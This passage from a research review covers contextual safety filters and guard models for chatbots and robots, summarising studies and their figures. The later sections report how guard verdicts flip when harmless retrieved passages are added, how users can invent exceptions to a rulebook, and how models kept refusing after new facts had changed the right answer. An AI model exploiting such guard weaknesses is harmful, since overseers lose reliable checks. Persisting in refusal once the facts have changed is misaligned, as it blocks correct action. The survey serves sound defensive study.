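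Neufeld and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simple game called the Merchant. A merchant collects wood and ore in a forest and carries them to market. Bandits attack in some areas, and the merchant can fight, try to escape, or negotiate by handing over its goods. A "pacifist" merchant must stay out of these dangerous areas, but must negotiate if it is in one. On their map, the merchant has to cross one dangerous area to get anywhere. It can avoid a second one, though the route through it is more profitable.

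| Method | Unavoidable dangerous area | Avoidable dangerous area |
|---|---|---|
| Formula for full compliance | Never leaves the area around its home | Never gets there |
| Formula for weak compliance | Enters | Enters |
| Normative supervisor | Enters and hands over its goods | Goes round |

Only the normative supervisor, a program that applies defeasible rules while the agent runs, produced the intended behaviour. The comparison is partly theoretical because the researchers worked out by hand what the formulas would allow instead of running them as shields. Temporal logic did better with exceptions. When the norm was to protect the forest but the merchant was allowed one piece of wood, the best route under the formula matched the supervisor's. Normative restraining bolts handle contrary-to-duty obligations differently, by penalising violations during training (AIhub, *Combining MORL with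 restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour*, 2025).

### Choosing the lesser evil at run time

The normative supervisor sits between a trained policy and its environment, much like a pre-shield. At every step it translates the current situation into facts, combines them with the norms and runs the theorem prover. It then removes any action that would break a norm. If no action complies, the supervisor keeps the actions that would break the fewest norms.

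Suppose the hospital robot comes round a corner and ends up between two people in conversation. Whatever it does next, it has already broken the norm against interrupting. Leaving silently would also break the norm about apologising, so the supervisor selects saying "excuse me" and leaving, which breaks only the first norm.

Neufeld tested the supervisor more thoroughly on versions of Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Eating a "power pellet" lets Pac-Man eat the ghosts for extra points, which the main norm forbade. In a small maze with one ghost, Pac-Man ate no ghosts in 1,000 games, but its share of wins fell from 68.5% to 46.6%. In the full-sized maze, two differently trained policies won 91.4% and 90.7% of games, and the supervisor did not noticeably reduce their success. They ate an average of 0.02 and 0.043 ghosts per game. The supervisor's records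 of each violation showed that Pac-Man had no compliant move in any of these cases, usually because it was trapped between two edible ghosts.

Better planning could have prevented some of these traps, but the supervisor checks only the next action. Neufeld compares this to a self-driving car that enters a one-way street leading to a private road. At the end, the car must either trespass or reverse illegally, and the supervisor can only choose between them. A shield, which looks ahead, could have kept the car out of the street. Neufeld also tried to prevent the traps with an extra norm against eating power pellets. Pac-Man then ate no ghosts, but it won only 13.9% of its games, because the supervisor always puts norms before the task.

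Counting violations is also a crude way to compare them. By default, waking a patient and blocking a corridor for a second would each count as one. The designer can make a violation count twice by duplicating the rule against it. When Neufeld duplicated the rule protecting one of the two ghosts, Pac-Man ate that ghost an average of 0.002 times per game, down from 0.023, and the other ghost 0.034 times, up from 0.02. A designer could represent Malle's five levels of prohibition, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden", with one to five copies of a rule. But five frowned-upon acts would then count as much as one forbidden act, which is rarely how people see it.

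An ordinary check took the supervisor 1.1 milliseconds (97 at most), and finding the lesser evil added 45.6 milliseconds on average and up to 114. That is fast enough for many purposes, such as deciding whether to enter a room, but a filter that checks motor commands 100 times a second has only 10 milliseconds for each. Designers can also calculate the number of violations for every situation in advance and store the results in a table, but the table, too, doubles in size with every additional fact.

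Explicit rules also make it easier to explain a decision. Scheutz and Little (2025), in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, note that an agent with explicit norms can cite them to justify what it did, even when the norms conflict. An agent that has only learned which actions to prefer can't justify its actions this way.

### Rules in ordinary language

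Every logical method requires someone to turn "emergency", "quiet" and "interrupt" into facts that are either true or false. Language models can skip this step and read the norm as people would write it. Anthropic's classifiers against weapons requests learned their written rules from training examples, so a new rule needs new examples and more training. Other guard models instead read the rules each time they run.

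One example is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025 in two sizes, with weights that anyone can download. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025), the company trained the models to label content by reasoning from a rulebook that the developer supplies. OpenAI calls this rulebook a policy, but it is different from the policy that chooses a system's actions. *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the documentation for a version offered by the software company Mozilla.ai, explains that the rulebook goes into the system message, the standing instructions that a model receives before any other text. A short added instruction makes the model end its answer with "VIOLATION" or "SAFE".

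For the chat assistant, a rulebook might read: "Flag any reply that insults someone. Quoting an insult to report or complain about it is allowed." That exception covers the patient writing a complaint about a stranger's insult, and nobody has to define "insult" or "quoting" as a variable. If the hospital later wants another exception, it can add a sentence.

The disadvantages are speed and accuracy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the approach for nuanced subjects, for developers who lack the examples to train a classifier, and for cases where label quality matters more than speed. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger model scored 46.3% on OpenAI's internal test with several rulebooks at once, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5, a much larger general-purpose model. Classifiers trained on tens of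 thousands of labelled examples still did better on complex tasks.

### How accurately models apply a rulebook

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, June 2026) is the most detailed benchmark of this ability. It contains 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots on subjects such as privacy, fraud and discrimination. Each conversation comes with three rulebooks, and the model has to list exactly which rules the conversation breaks.

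In the easiest rulebook, the rules are independent. The second adds exceptions, which can cancel a violation, and conditions, which can turn acceptable behaviour into a violation. In one example, a user's deadline and pressure from an editor trigger an exception that waives an ordinary privacy rule, but the exception also requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop compiling data until lawyers have approved it. The third has the same kinds of rule but expresses them through fictional concepts, so that models can't rely on what they already know about safety rules.

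The researchers rank GPT-5.5 as the best model overall. It found the exact set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases with independent rules, 35.3% with exceptions and conditions, and 12.9% with the unfamiliar framework. Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly better with the independent rules and the unfamiliar framework.

| Measure | Model | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Unfamiliar framework |
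|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact set found | GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Partial match | GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 56.8% | 32.9% |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.8% | 51.1% | 31.0% |
| | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 56.8% | 12.1% | 2.1% |
| Disagreement (lower is better) | GPT-5.5 | 10.3% | 15.3% | 30.8% |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.4% | 20.9% | 36.8% |
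| | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 18.0% | 52.3% | 67.7% |

Finding the exact set of broken rules is much harder than deciding whether to block. The average conversation breaks between five and seven rules, and a filter that spots any one of them has a reason to block. The partial-match score is more lenient and averages the results at four levels of strictness. If a conversation breaks six rules, an answer that misses one and wrongly adds another still counts as a match at two of those levels. The disagreement rate is the number of missed and wrongly added rules divided by the number of rules that either the model or the answer key lists.

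Judging by the disagreement rates, exceptions also seem to be less of a problem for the best model than the exact scores indicate. The second rulebook averages 28.7 rules, compared with 16.1 in the first, which gives more chances for a mistake. By a rough calculation, GPT-5.5 misjudged about 4% of the rules in both rulebooks, and between 6% and 9% with the unfamiliar framework. Much of the drop from 54.0% to 35.3% may therefore come from the length of the rulebook. The comparison is imperfect because a smaller share of the rules in the second rulebook are broken, so a model can more often be right just by assuming a rule wasn't broken.

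The models' errors are relevant to social norms. When the rules were independent of each other, models often reacted to keywords without checking who was speaking or whether the speaker endorsed the statement. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a view as the chatbot's own when the chatbot had only attributed it to someone else or had denied it. A guard model that makes this mistake would flag the patient's complaint because it contains the insult. When the rulebook had exceptions, models often applied one because a single phrase seemed to fit, and overlooked other details that ruled it out.

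Zhang and colleagues improved accuracy by asking about one rule at a time and supplying only the relevant parts of the rulebook. On the rulebook with exceptions, this raised exact matches from 2.0% to 42.3% for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and from 35.3% to 51.5% for GPT-5.5, but it requires a separate query for every rule. Letting GPT-5.5 reason for longer also raised its partial-match score, by 5.5 points with exceptions and by 14.5 points with the unfamiliar framework.

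The benchmark has no human baseline, so nobody knows how trained moderators would perform with a list of 33 rules about fictional concepts. Language models wrote the conversations and the rulebooks, and a majority vote among three models determined the correct answers. Experts reviewed a sample of these answers and agreed with more than 90% of them. Because the typical conversation breaks several rules, the results provide little information about how often a guard model would block a conversation that breaks none.

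### The spirit of a norm

A filter that applied every written rule perfectly could still behave badly if the wording failed to capture the point of the norm. Arnold and Scheutz (2023) argue in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* that this is a general problem. People are supposed to wait at a red light, but not if the light is broken and never changes. Someone who offers an elderly passenger a seat but stays in it has missed the point. A "Take One" sign on a plate of cookies does not allow the host to let each guest take one and then carry off the plate, even though nobody took more than one cookie.

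The hospital robot could make similar mistakes. If a visitor asks it for directions, politeness requires an answer, but a robot that stops in the middle of a busy corridor to give one obeys the norm badly. In a real case from Pittsburgh, a delivery robot waited for the light at a crossing, as it normally should, but it stood on the sloped part of the kerb and blocked a wheelchair user's only way off the road.

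Arnold and Scheutz argue that adding an exception for each of these cases may still fail to capture the spirit of a norm, because people judge new situations by the norm's purpose, which its wording usually leaves out. They also don't expect data alone to solve the problem, since examples of praised and criticised behaviour may not show why people enforced a norm in one case and not in another. They still want robots to combine explicit norms with common-sense reasoning and learning from data, because people can inspect and criticise explicit norms.

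One response is that capable language models already have much of this common sense and can work out a rule's purpose from its text. If the rule is "be quiet at night so that patients can sleep", a guard model can infer that the robot may whisper an answer to a patient who is awake, or shout if there is a fire, even if the designer didn't foresee either case.

The results from *SafePyramid* bear on this only indirectly. The benefit of longer reasoning suggests that models can work out the implications of rules they have never seen. But the benchmark tests whether models apply rules as written, and it uses fictional concepts to remove the background knowledge a model would use to infer a rule's purpose. The tendency to apply exceptions too readily is a warning, because if a guard model may depart from the wording for a good reason, some users will invent one. In one test conversation, a start-up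 owner wants to store families' voice recordings without asking for consent each time, and cites investors, deadlines and a supposed research exemption.

A filter that follows the purpose of a rule is also harder to predict. A nurse who reads "no sound above 40 decibels between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m." knows what the robot will do tonight. If the rule is "let patients sleep", she has to guess how the guard model will interpret it.

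## How a robot's filter reads the scene

A chatbot's guard model receives the text it has to judge, but a robot's filter must infer from camera images and distance readings whether there is a wet floor, a sleeping patient or a conversation ahead. Engineers used to avoid this problem by specifying in advance which objects mattered and how much room to leave around them. Newer designs use three components. A vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images, infers which rules apply. A perception system locates the people and objects that the rules mention. A barrier function then keeps the robot out of the resulting region, using the same kind of quadratic program as in the distance example.

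### From a picture to a boundary

Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, describe a filter called CORE. It starts with no map or list of rules, only a general instruction, such as to follow pedestrian social norms. Its vision-language model must express its rules as predicates, each combining a kind of object with one of four spatial relations.

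| Predicate | When the model should use the relation | Part of the image it selects |
|---|---|---|
| ON(floor) | Surfaces meant for travel | The floor |
| NEAR(desk) | Solid objects the robot could hit | The desk itself |
| AROUND(wet floor sign) | Things with dangerous or socially off-limits surroundings | The sign and a margin around it |
| BETWEEN(cones) | Objects arranged to close off an area | The cones and the space between them |

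The prompt names general categories instead of particular objects, such as anything, living or not, that commands a "buffer of respect". The model must also briefly justify its choices before it lists the predicates. Removing this step lowered accuracy on a set of 100 images from 91% to 61% for safe regions and from 85% to 77% for unsafe ones.

Suppose the hospital robot comes to a corridor with a wet-floor sign. The model lists ON(floor) as safe and AROUND(wet floor sign) as unsafe. A second model marks the pixels that belong to the floor and the sign. The software enlarges the patch for the sign and subtracts it from the safe area. Depth readings then place each pixel on a floor plan with cells 20 cm wide, and the filter counts how many safe and unsafe points fall into each cell. Its estimate that a cell is safe is

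P(safe) = n_safe / (n_safe + n_unsafe).

Cells that score at least 0.5 form the safe region. The barrier function h is the distance to the edge of this region and is negative outside it. CORE uses a gain of 0.25 per second, so the robot may approach the edge at up to 0.25 m/s from a metre away and up to 0.05 m/s from 20 cm away.

Several of these steps handle soft norms poorly because they turn a matter of degree into a yes or no. The model can include AROUND(person) or leave it out, but it has no way to mark passing close as slightly rude rather than outrageous. The software enlarges every AROUND patch with the same 50-pixel setting, whether it belongs to a sign or a person. The margin in metres also changes with distance, because 50 pixels on the real robot's camera span about 27 cm at 3 m and 63 cm at 7 m.

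The cut-off loses more information. If 60 of the 100 points in a cell are safe, the robot may drive there just as if all 100 were, but if only 49 are safe, it may not. Like the probabilities in a shield, these counts reflect uncertainty, not how much a person would mind the robot being there. The barrier function makes the robot slow down gradually, but only as it approaches an edge that the earlier steps have already fixed. This hardly matters for a wet floor, which needs a boundary anyway.

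### How well CORE works

The researchers tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential street. In half of the 60 runs, the policy steered the robot somewhere it should not go, such as past a line of cones or onto the grass. In the other half, the route was acceptable and the filter had to allow it.

| Filter | Acceptable routes completed | Unacceptable routes prevented |
|---|---|---|
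| Oracle (CORE with the correct rules supplied) | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| CORE | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Rules written before the robot saw the scene | 28 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The most informative comparison is with the third filter, which used a language model with the same instructions about spatial relations but no images. It could therefore produce only generic rules, such as avoiding hazard signs. On a real four-legged robot in a laboratory, CORE succeeded in 13 of 15 runs of each type, and most of its failures came from putting a rule in the wrong place.

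These results are good for hazards and restricted areas, but the evidence on manners is much thinner. Only one of the six unacceptable simulated routes, accounting for five runs, involved getting too close to a person. Ravichandran and colleagues scored the robot's route in each run, but nobody who shared a space with the robot rated its behaviour.

CORE's safety proof also assumes that a map update never reclassifies the robot's current position from safe to unsafe, so the filter must recognise a danger before the robot enters it. The vision-language model takes about 4.4 seconds per image, during which the robot can travel 1.5 m at its top speed of 0.35 m/s. The system also discards readings from less than 3 m away, because close objects block the camera's view of the scene. A visitor who steps out of a doorway 2 m ahead is therefore too close for the filter to add to its map.

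Unlike a wet floor, people move, and the space they expect around them moves with them. If two visitors stop on either side of the robot and start talking, the space between them becomes off limits while the robot is already in it, and the proof no longer applies. The filter also accumulates its counts, so a cell that someone has left stays closed until the new safe points catch up with the old unsafe ones. The researchers leave changing environments to future work.

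Even for stationary dangers, the guarantee is probabilistic. The model identified 85% of unsafe regions in the test images, and the researchers use 75% as a cautious estimate of its success rate per look. They assume it looks about every three seconds, which is more often than the average they measured, so the robot gets three looks while it covers 4 m. They calculate that at least 90% of trips will be safe. But this assumes that the 75% holds in every kind of setting. If the model fails every time in a quarter of settings, more looks don't help and the guarantee drops to 75%. In one failed run, the model listed a bin and a table as obstacles but missed a wet-floor sign in plain view.

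### The same punch at a wall or a person

CORE limits where a robot may go. A humanoid robot often also needs limits on how it moves its arms and legs, because the same movement can be harmless or dangerous depending on what is in front of it. *CSF* (contextual safety filtering; Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) filters the output of motion generators, models that turn a command such as "throw a forward punch" into a whole-body movement.

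Each rule names an unsafe behaviour and whom it protects, for example striking a child. The motion generator itself produces two reference motions, an unsafe one from the rule's description and a safe one from a harmless version of the command. The filter then measures how far the proposed motion x lies in the unsafe direction:

m(x) = −⟨x − x_safe, x_unsafe − x_safe⟩ / ‖x_unsafe − x_safe‖.

The angle brackets mean that the filter multiplies the corresponding numbers in the two differences and adds the results. The margin m is zero at the safe reference and falls as the motion shifts towards the unsafe one.

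Suppose two numbers describe a motion: how far the fist goes forward and how far the head turns. The safe reference is (0, 0), the unsafe one is (2, 0), and the generator proposes (1.5, 0.5). The margin is −1.5. The smallest correction that brings the margin to zero changes the motion to (0, 0.5), so the robot still turns its head but keeps its fist back. Real motions need far more numbers (one of the generators uses 417), but the calculation is the same. For three of the four generators in the study, the filter also pulls the whole motion partway toward the safe reference. With a pull of one half, the result would be (0, 0.25).

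A context gate determines which rules the filter enforces. It switches a rule on if the command resembles an unsafe description more than a harmless one, or if the camera detects someone the rule protects. "Punch the wall" sounds harmless, but if a person is in view, the rule switches on and the filter redirects the punch. The gate compares labels and doesn't use the person's position, so a trainer standing well to one side of a punchbag would activate the rule just as someone in front of it would. Although the margin is graded, the gate is either on or off, and an active rule pushes every negative margin towards zero.

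In tests with 2,688 motion clips, danger events fell by 90% for three generators and by 80% for the fourth. A danger event was a sustained burst of fast, extended movement beyond a threshold that the researchers set from harmless motions. The gate selected the right rule in every unsafe case, but the benchmark supplied the list of people and objects in each scene, so it did not test whether the system could find them in an image.

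The researchers also report that the filter preserved 88% to 100% of harmless motions, depending on the generator. But a motion counted as preserved if the change was within the generator's normal variation or if the filter had moved it closer to the safe reference, so a relaxed walk that came out stiffer could still count. The filter did less well on another measure, a scale where 0 is the original harmless motion and 1 is standing still. Its effect ranged from 0.21 for the best generator to 0.64 for the worst.

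On a real Unitree G1 humanoid with a camera, the filter blocked punches when a person was present, allowed the same punch at a pillar, and redirected a punch already under way when someone walked into view. A full filter call takes about a millisecond because the gate only compares labels instead of reasoning about the scene. Yang and colleagues measured the motions but did not ask people near the robot how they perceived it. The rules they tested all concern violence, on which people's opinions would hardly differ.

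### Treating people differently from furniture

A robot that only avoids obstacles gives a person and a chair of the same size equal room. *Safe-SAGE* (Yang, Bena and colleagues, 2026) treats them differently without using a language model. The system detects people with a small vision model and keeps track of them after they leave the camera's view. It then fills the free space with a field of arrows. The arrows point away from each obstacle at its surface and also point sideways a little further out, which steers the robot to one side as it passes.

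The arrows are longer around people than around objects, with strengths of 1.7 and 0.5. They enter the barrier condition as

v · u ≥ −γh,

where v is the arrow at the robot's position, u its velocity and γ a gain. If the robot heads straight for an obstacle, its speed can be at most γh divided by the length of the arrow. Close to the surface and at the same value of h, it may therefore approach a chair 3.4 times as fast as a person. The boundary at h = 0 stays in place for both.

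This arrangement suits soft norms better than CORE's fixed margin because the robot can avoid some things more strongly than others while collisions remain strictly forbidden. But the designers set the strength of avoidance by hand and distinguished only between people and objects. The robot keeps as far from the nurse waiting for her medicine as from a stranger, and it passes on the same side whatever the local custom.

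In one test, a person walked towards the robot and trapped it between themselves and three walls. With *Safe-SAGE*, the robot settled 32 cm past the centre of the remaining space, away from the person. With equal strengths for people and objects, it stayed almost exactly in the centre. In another test, the robot could start up to 0.75 m to one side and still cross over to pass the person on the intended side, compared with −0.1 m for the ordinary filter. Yang, Bena and colleagues call this "social compliance", but they measured only distances and offsets. It is unknown whether the person felt less crowded or noticed which side the robot passed on.

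### Taking instructions

People can also make a filter contextual by telling it what they want. In *From Words to Safety*, Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025) use a language model to translate instructions into five fields: the type of constraint, the object, a distance to keep, a maximum speed and a maximum turning speed. A perception system locates the object, and the filter simulates possible movements a short way ahead to find one that meets the constraint.

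One of their examples is a nurse who tells a delivery robot to "be quiet around the patient's bed". The form has no field for sound, so the system has to express quietness as distance or speed. A slow robot is probably quieter, but it could still beep or make announcements beside the bed without violating anything on the form. As with CORE's four relations, the filter can enforce only the part of a norm that its vocabulary can express.

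GPT-4o filled in the forms correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight. In simulated homes and gardens, the robot reached its goal without breaking a constraint in 92% of runs with instructions such as "avoid going beneath the table", and in 90% with instructions to slow down. With vague instructions, such as being extra careful near stairs, the figure was 60%, based on only two instructions with five runs each. The robot never violated the constraint in those ten runs, but it ran out of time in four, either because the perception system had marked too large an area as off limits or because the filter kept overriding the policy. The tests counted violations and arrivals in static environments, with nobody present for the robot to disturb.

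A fixed form at least lets people check how the system has understood them. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, drop the form and train one neural network to estimate from the camera images and the written constraint whether an action will lead to a violation. They tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to move a block without touching certain objects. The filter cut collisions from 76% of runs to 46%, but successful placements fell from 100% to 40%.

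The filter responded to the wording. In scenes with two objects, the arm touched the one it was supposed to avoid in 26% of runs and the one it was allowed to touch in 74%. With objects that were not in the filter's training data, the gap narrowed, with rates of 52% and 60%. The tests measured only contact and task success, and involved no people.

Tabbara and colleagues had hoped to train such filters on verdicts from vision-language models. They showed eleven models 500 images, half of which contained a violation, and asked whether the robot had disturbed an object it was supposed to leave alone. The best model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, was right 75.8% of the time but detected only 56.4% of the violations. Two models answered "no violation" every time, which scores 50% on this test but would be useless in a filter. Two others detected fewer than 2% of the violations. The task is difficult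 because a single image may not show whether an object has moved. Questions about manners require a judgement in addition to physical facts like these.

### How well models judge physical norms

Benchmarks test that judgement separately from the rest of the filter, and some mainly cover physical safety. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced ASIMOV, a set of tests of whether models recognise dangerous situations that a collision limit would miss. It also generates written rules for robots from examples of undesirable situations, then amends those rules automatically. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), a report on Google's robot models, uses ASIMOV questions about images and possible injuries. These tests suit rules such as not putting a soft toy on a stove, but a model could do well on them and still be unable to judge when to interrupt someone.

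*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests manners more directly, with 1,853 questions about first-person videos of people. In one, a hiking companion is stuck in mud, and the wish to help conflicts with the need to stay safe. The model has to pick the most appropriate of five actions and the best reason for it. People got both right 92.4% of the time, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did so 53.7% of the time. Over 70% of errors came from reasoning about norms and fewer than 25% from misperceiving the scene, so better cameras would not have helped much. The benchmark's human judgements are about what people should do, and people may expect something different from a robot in the same situation.

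Newer models are much better at a related task. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) put models in charge of a simulated household robot for 750 scored episodes, in which the models had to choose when to speak, what to fetch and what to keep to themselves. The last column of the table averages a separate score for whether the model attempted an appropriate response, even if it failed to carry it out. A filter depends more on choosing an appropriate response than on fetching things.

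| Model | All episodes passed | Several people's interests | Safety | Household's own norms | Appropriate response attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.5% | 77% | 78% | 85% | 89% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 82.0% | 71% | 79% | 87% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.3% | 71% | 86% | 82% | 86% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.7% | 30% | 48% | 49% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 13% | 22% | 37% | 53% |

The last two rows matter most for the filters in use so far. Feng and colleagues used GPT-4o, and CORE runs on Gemma 3 27B, which fits on a single graphics card and is an older model in the same family as Gemma 4 31B. A stronger model would probably infer better rules, but it also has to answer in time. When Ravichandran and colleagues tried a model that reasons at length before answering, it took 26.6 seconds per image and was less accurate than Gemma.

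The models were good at following norms that someone had told them. In one set of episodes, a household celebrating the Korean New Year had its own rules, such as serving elders before children. When the researchers reversed some of these rules, the models still passed 56 of the 57 cases they had passed before. They were worse at tracking what each person knew or believed, which a filter for "do not interrupt" or "keep this private" would need to do. They averaged 66% on such episodes, compared with 87% on remembering people's preferences and habits.

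*LUDIUS* used language models to play the household, and no real residents rated the robot. Whether an episode passed was determined from the simulator's records or by another language model. In a sample, that model's verdicts matched the majority of three human annotators about 90% of the time. Each episode also has only one correct outcome, which removes much of the disagreement that real households would have.

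A filter that can only block actions would fail some episodes. In one, a small child mistakes a cup of wine for juice and asks the robot for it. To pass, the robot has to move the cup away as well as refuse, because the cup is within her reach.

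## What a language filter sees and what it misses

What a language filter can take into account depends on the text developers give it. The simplest guard model receives only the assistant's reply. Others also receive the user's prompt, the whole conversation, the user's role, or the current state of the systems the assistant controls. A filter misses different things depending on which of these inputs it lacks.

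| Missing input | What the guard can't tell |
|---|---|
| The user's prompt | Whether "Yes, mix them in equal parts" refers to flour and sugar or to two cleaning products |
| The earlier conversation | Whether a question about a woman's working hours follows questions about where she lives and when she is alone |
| The user's role | Whether the person asking for a patient's diagnosis is her doctor or her employer |
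| The state of the world | Whether a program that is rewriting thousands of files is compressing an archive or encrypting the files for ransom |

Liu, Kim and colleagues point out in *MTMCS-Bench* that most tests of contextual safety use a single exchange and often miss harmful intent that emerges gradually. The same reply can also carry different risks for different people, according to *Personalized Safety in LLMs*. Advice on fasting, for example, may be fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder.

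A guard also needs information about how reliable each input is. A hospital's login system can confirm that a user is a nurse, but anyone can type "I'm a nurse".

### The same request in different contexts

People judge the same request differently depending on its context. A request for a phishing email, for instance, might come from a company that wants to train its staff or from someone who wants to steal passwords. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of context in *CASE-Bench*. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* summary page, they wrote one safe and one unsafe context for each of 450 harmful-looking requests, and about 21 people judged each of the resulting 900 items. Context had a large and statistically significant effect on the judgements (p < 0.0001).

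Seven language models judged the same items and agreed with the human majority on 78% (GPT-4o) to 89% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of them. The models date from 2024, so current ones may do better. Commercial models disagreed with people most noticeably in safe contexts, where a mistake means treating an acceptable request as unsafe.

The benchmark also contains one hard constraint. Requests about crimes against children count as unsafe in every context, according to its public repository, BriansIDP's *CASE-Bench*.

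### When new facts reverse the right action

In both *CASE-Bench* and *SafePyramid*, the text contains everything the model needs. But a guard that checks an agent's actions may lack the fact it needs to judge them. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (Choi and Kwon, 2026) tests this with 24 scenarios in which an agent manages computer systems, data, payments or physical equipment.

In one scenario, an agent sees a background process writing a lot of data to a company's file server. A compression job due at that time would look the same, so the agent should be cautious, log the activity and wait for a member of staff. Then a monitor reports that the process has changed over 4,000 files in 90 seconds, filled them with random-looking data and added ".locked" to their names. This is almost certainly ransomware, and the agent should now stop the process immediately, because waiting would let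 the attacker finish.

The researchers tested four guards. The first searched for fixed text patterns, and the second was Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta. The third was a language model that compared each action with a fixed company policy. These three received only the action. The fourth was the same language model, but it also received the current state of the system. Each guard judged the 24 actions that the update had made harmful and the 24 it had made correct, plus six plainly destructive actions to check that the guards worked at all.

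| Guard | Outdated actions caught (of 24) | Destructive actions caught (of 6) | Correct actions wrongly flagged (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Language model with fixed policy | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Language model with fixed policy and current state | 24 | 6 | 0 |

Nine of the missed cases were catastrophic, such as failing to stop a robot arm that was swinging towards a worker. The results were the same in three runs. With a different language model as the state-aware judge, the guard still caught all 24 outdated actions and wrongly flagged one correct action.

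The three zeros are not very surprising, because a guard that receives only the words "log and wait" has to give the same verdict whether the process is an archive job or ransomware. If it had flagged waiting after the situation changed, it would also have flagged waiting in the original situation, where waiting was right. Even a better classifier would need more information to tell the two cases apart.

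The fourth guard's perfect score is also partly a product of the study's design. Choi and Kwon describe it as an upper bound, because the guard received the same clues as the agent. In a real system, someone would have to pick the decisive reading out of many irrelevant ones. The sample is small and handmade, and few people would dispute the consequences in its scenarios. The false-alarm figure covers only correct interventions after the update, so it doesn't show how often this guard would object to waiting on an ordinary night.

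To apply a social norm, a filter often needs facts that are harder to obtain than a file monitor's report. A filter that checks a hospital assistant's messages might approve a cheerful reminder about a patient's appointment because it has no record that the patient died that morning.

### Models that keep to the old rule

A model that has the new facts may still not use them. In the other part of their study, Choi and Kwon gave 12 language models, without any filter, 351 multiple-choice dilemmas from a safety benchmark. The dilemmas involved conflicts between human safety and the AI's own survival, the division of scarce resources, or temptations for the AI to evade oversight. Each had a second version with an update that changed the correct answer.

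The researchers then took the dilemmas that each model had first answered correctly and measured how often it gave the same answer after the update. The average was 32.4%, compared with 15.1% on commonsense questions altered in the same way. Rates on the safety dilemmas ranged from 16.2% for Qwen3-32B to 77.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Every model did worse on safety than on common sense, though excluding Llama 3.1 8B reduces the average gap from 17.4 to 13.9 percentage points.

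The models had rarely overlooked the update. Across 121 written explanations of wrong answers, 10 of the 11 models in this analysis acknowledged the new facts every time. In 76% of the explanations, the model refused that kind of action whatever the situation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also treated the update as invented or manipulative in 67% of its explanations, compared with 3% for the other capable models.

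Choi and Kwon consider this suspicion excessive, partly because Claude never showed it on the commonsense questions. But they acknowledge that a written update looks just like a claim from a user, and that a model that readily accepts such claims may be easier to manipulate. Guard models face the same trade-off, so it helps if they can tell a file monitor's report from a user's message.

### When extra context misleads

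Guards also react to context that should make no difference. Many assistants search a collection of documents and add the results to the user's prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such documents affect guards. Three versions of Llama Guard and two general-purpose gpt-oss models from OpenAI judged 6,795 harmful requests, with and without five harmless Wikipedia passages added to each. The passages did not make any request less harmful, so the verdicts should have stayed the same.

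| What the guard judged | Average share of verdicts that changed | Range across guards | Share of changes from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | 10.9% | 3–24% | 72% |
| Assistant's reply | 8.4% | 5–15% | 64% |

Every request was harmful, so a change from right to wrong meant the guard now let a harmful request through. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable on requests. It changed 24% of its verdicts, about nine in ten of them for the worse. The 64% figure for replies is less precise because the researchers checked only 150 of the changed verdicts by hand.

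A single passage caused most of the changes, and adding more had little further effect. Replacing the relevant passages with random ones made some guards more stable and others less. A guard's performance on requests also did not reliably predict its performance on replies. For example, the smaller gpt-oss model was the second most stable on requests but the least stable on replies. She et al. tried letting the models reason for longer and using a prompt that took the added context into account, but neither helped much.

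Developers therefore can't simply give a guard everything that might be relevant. The guard has to distinguish text that should reverse its verdict, such as the file monitor's report, from text that shouldn't, such as an encyclopedia article. As a precaution, developers can test a guard with the same kinds of added text it will receive in use.

### Reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are a good test of whether a filter can apply a social norm, because the same word can be an insult from an outsider and a sign of pride or affection within the group it targets. The meaning often depends on the author's identity, which a short post may not reveal.

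Earlier models did badly even when researchers supplied that information. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) built a test set by inserting different LGBTQ+ slurs into 109 tweets by non-binary people. Transgender and non-binary annotators judged whether each text would be harmful if written by a member of the targeted group and if written by an outsider. Telling five models who the author was and asking for step-by-step reasoning helped only a little. The models did worst on texts that themselves suggested the author belonged to the group. On these, no language model scored above 0.24 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

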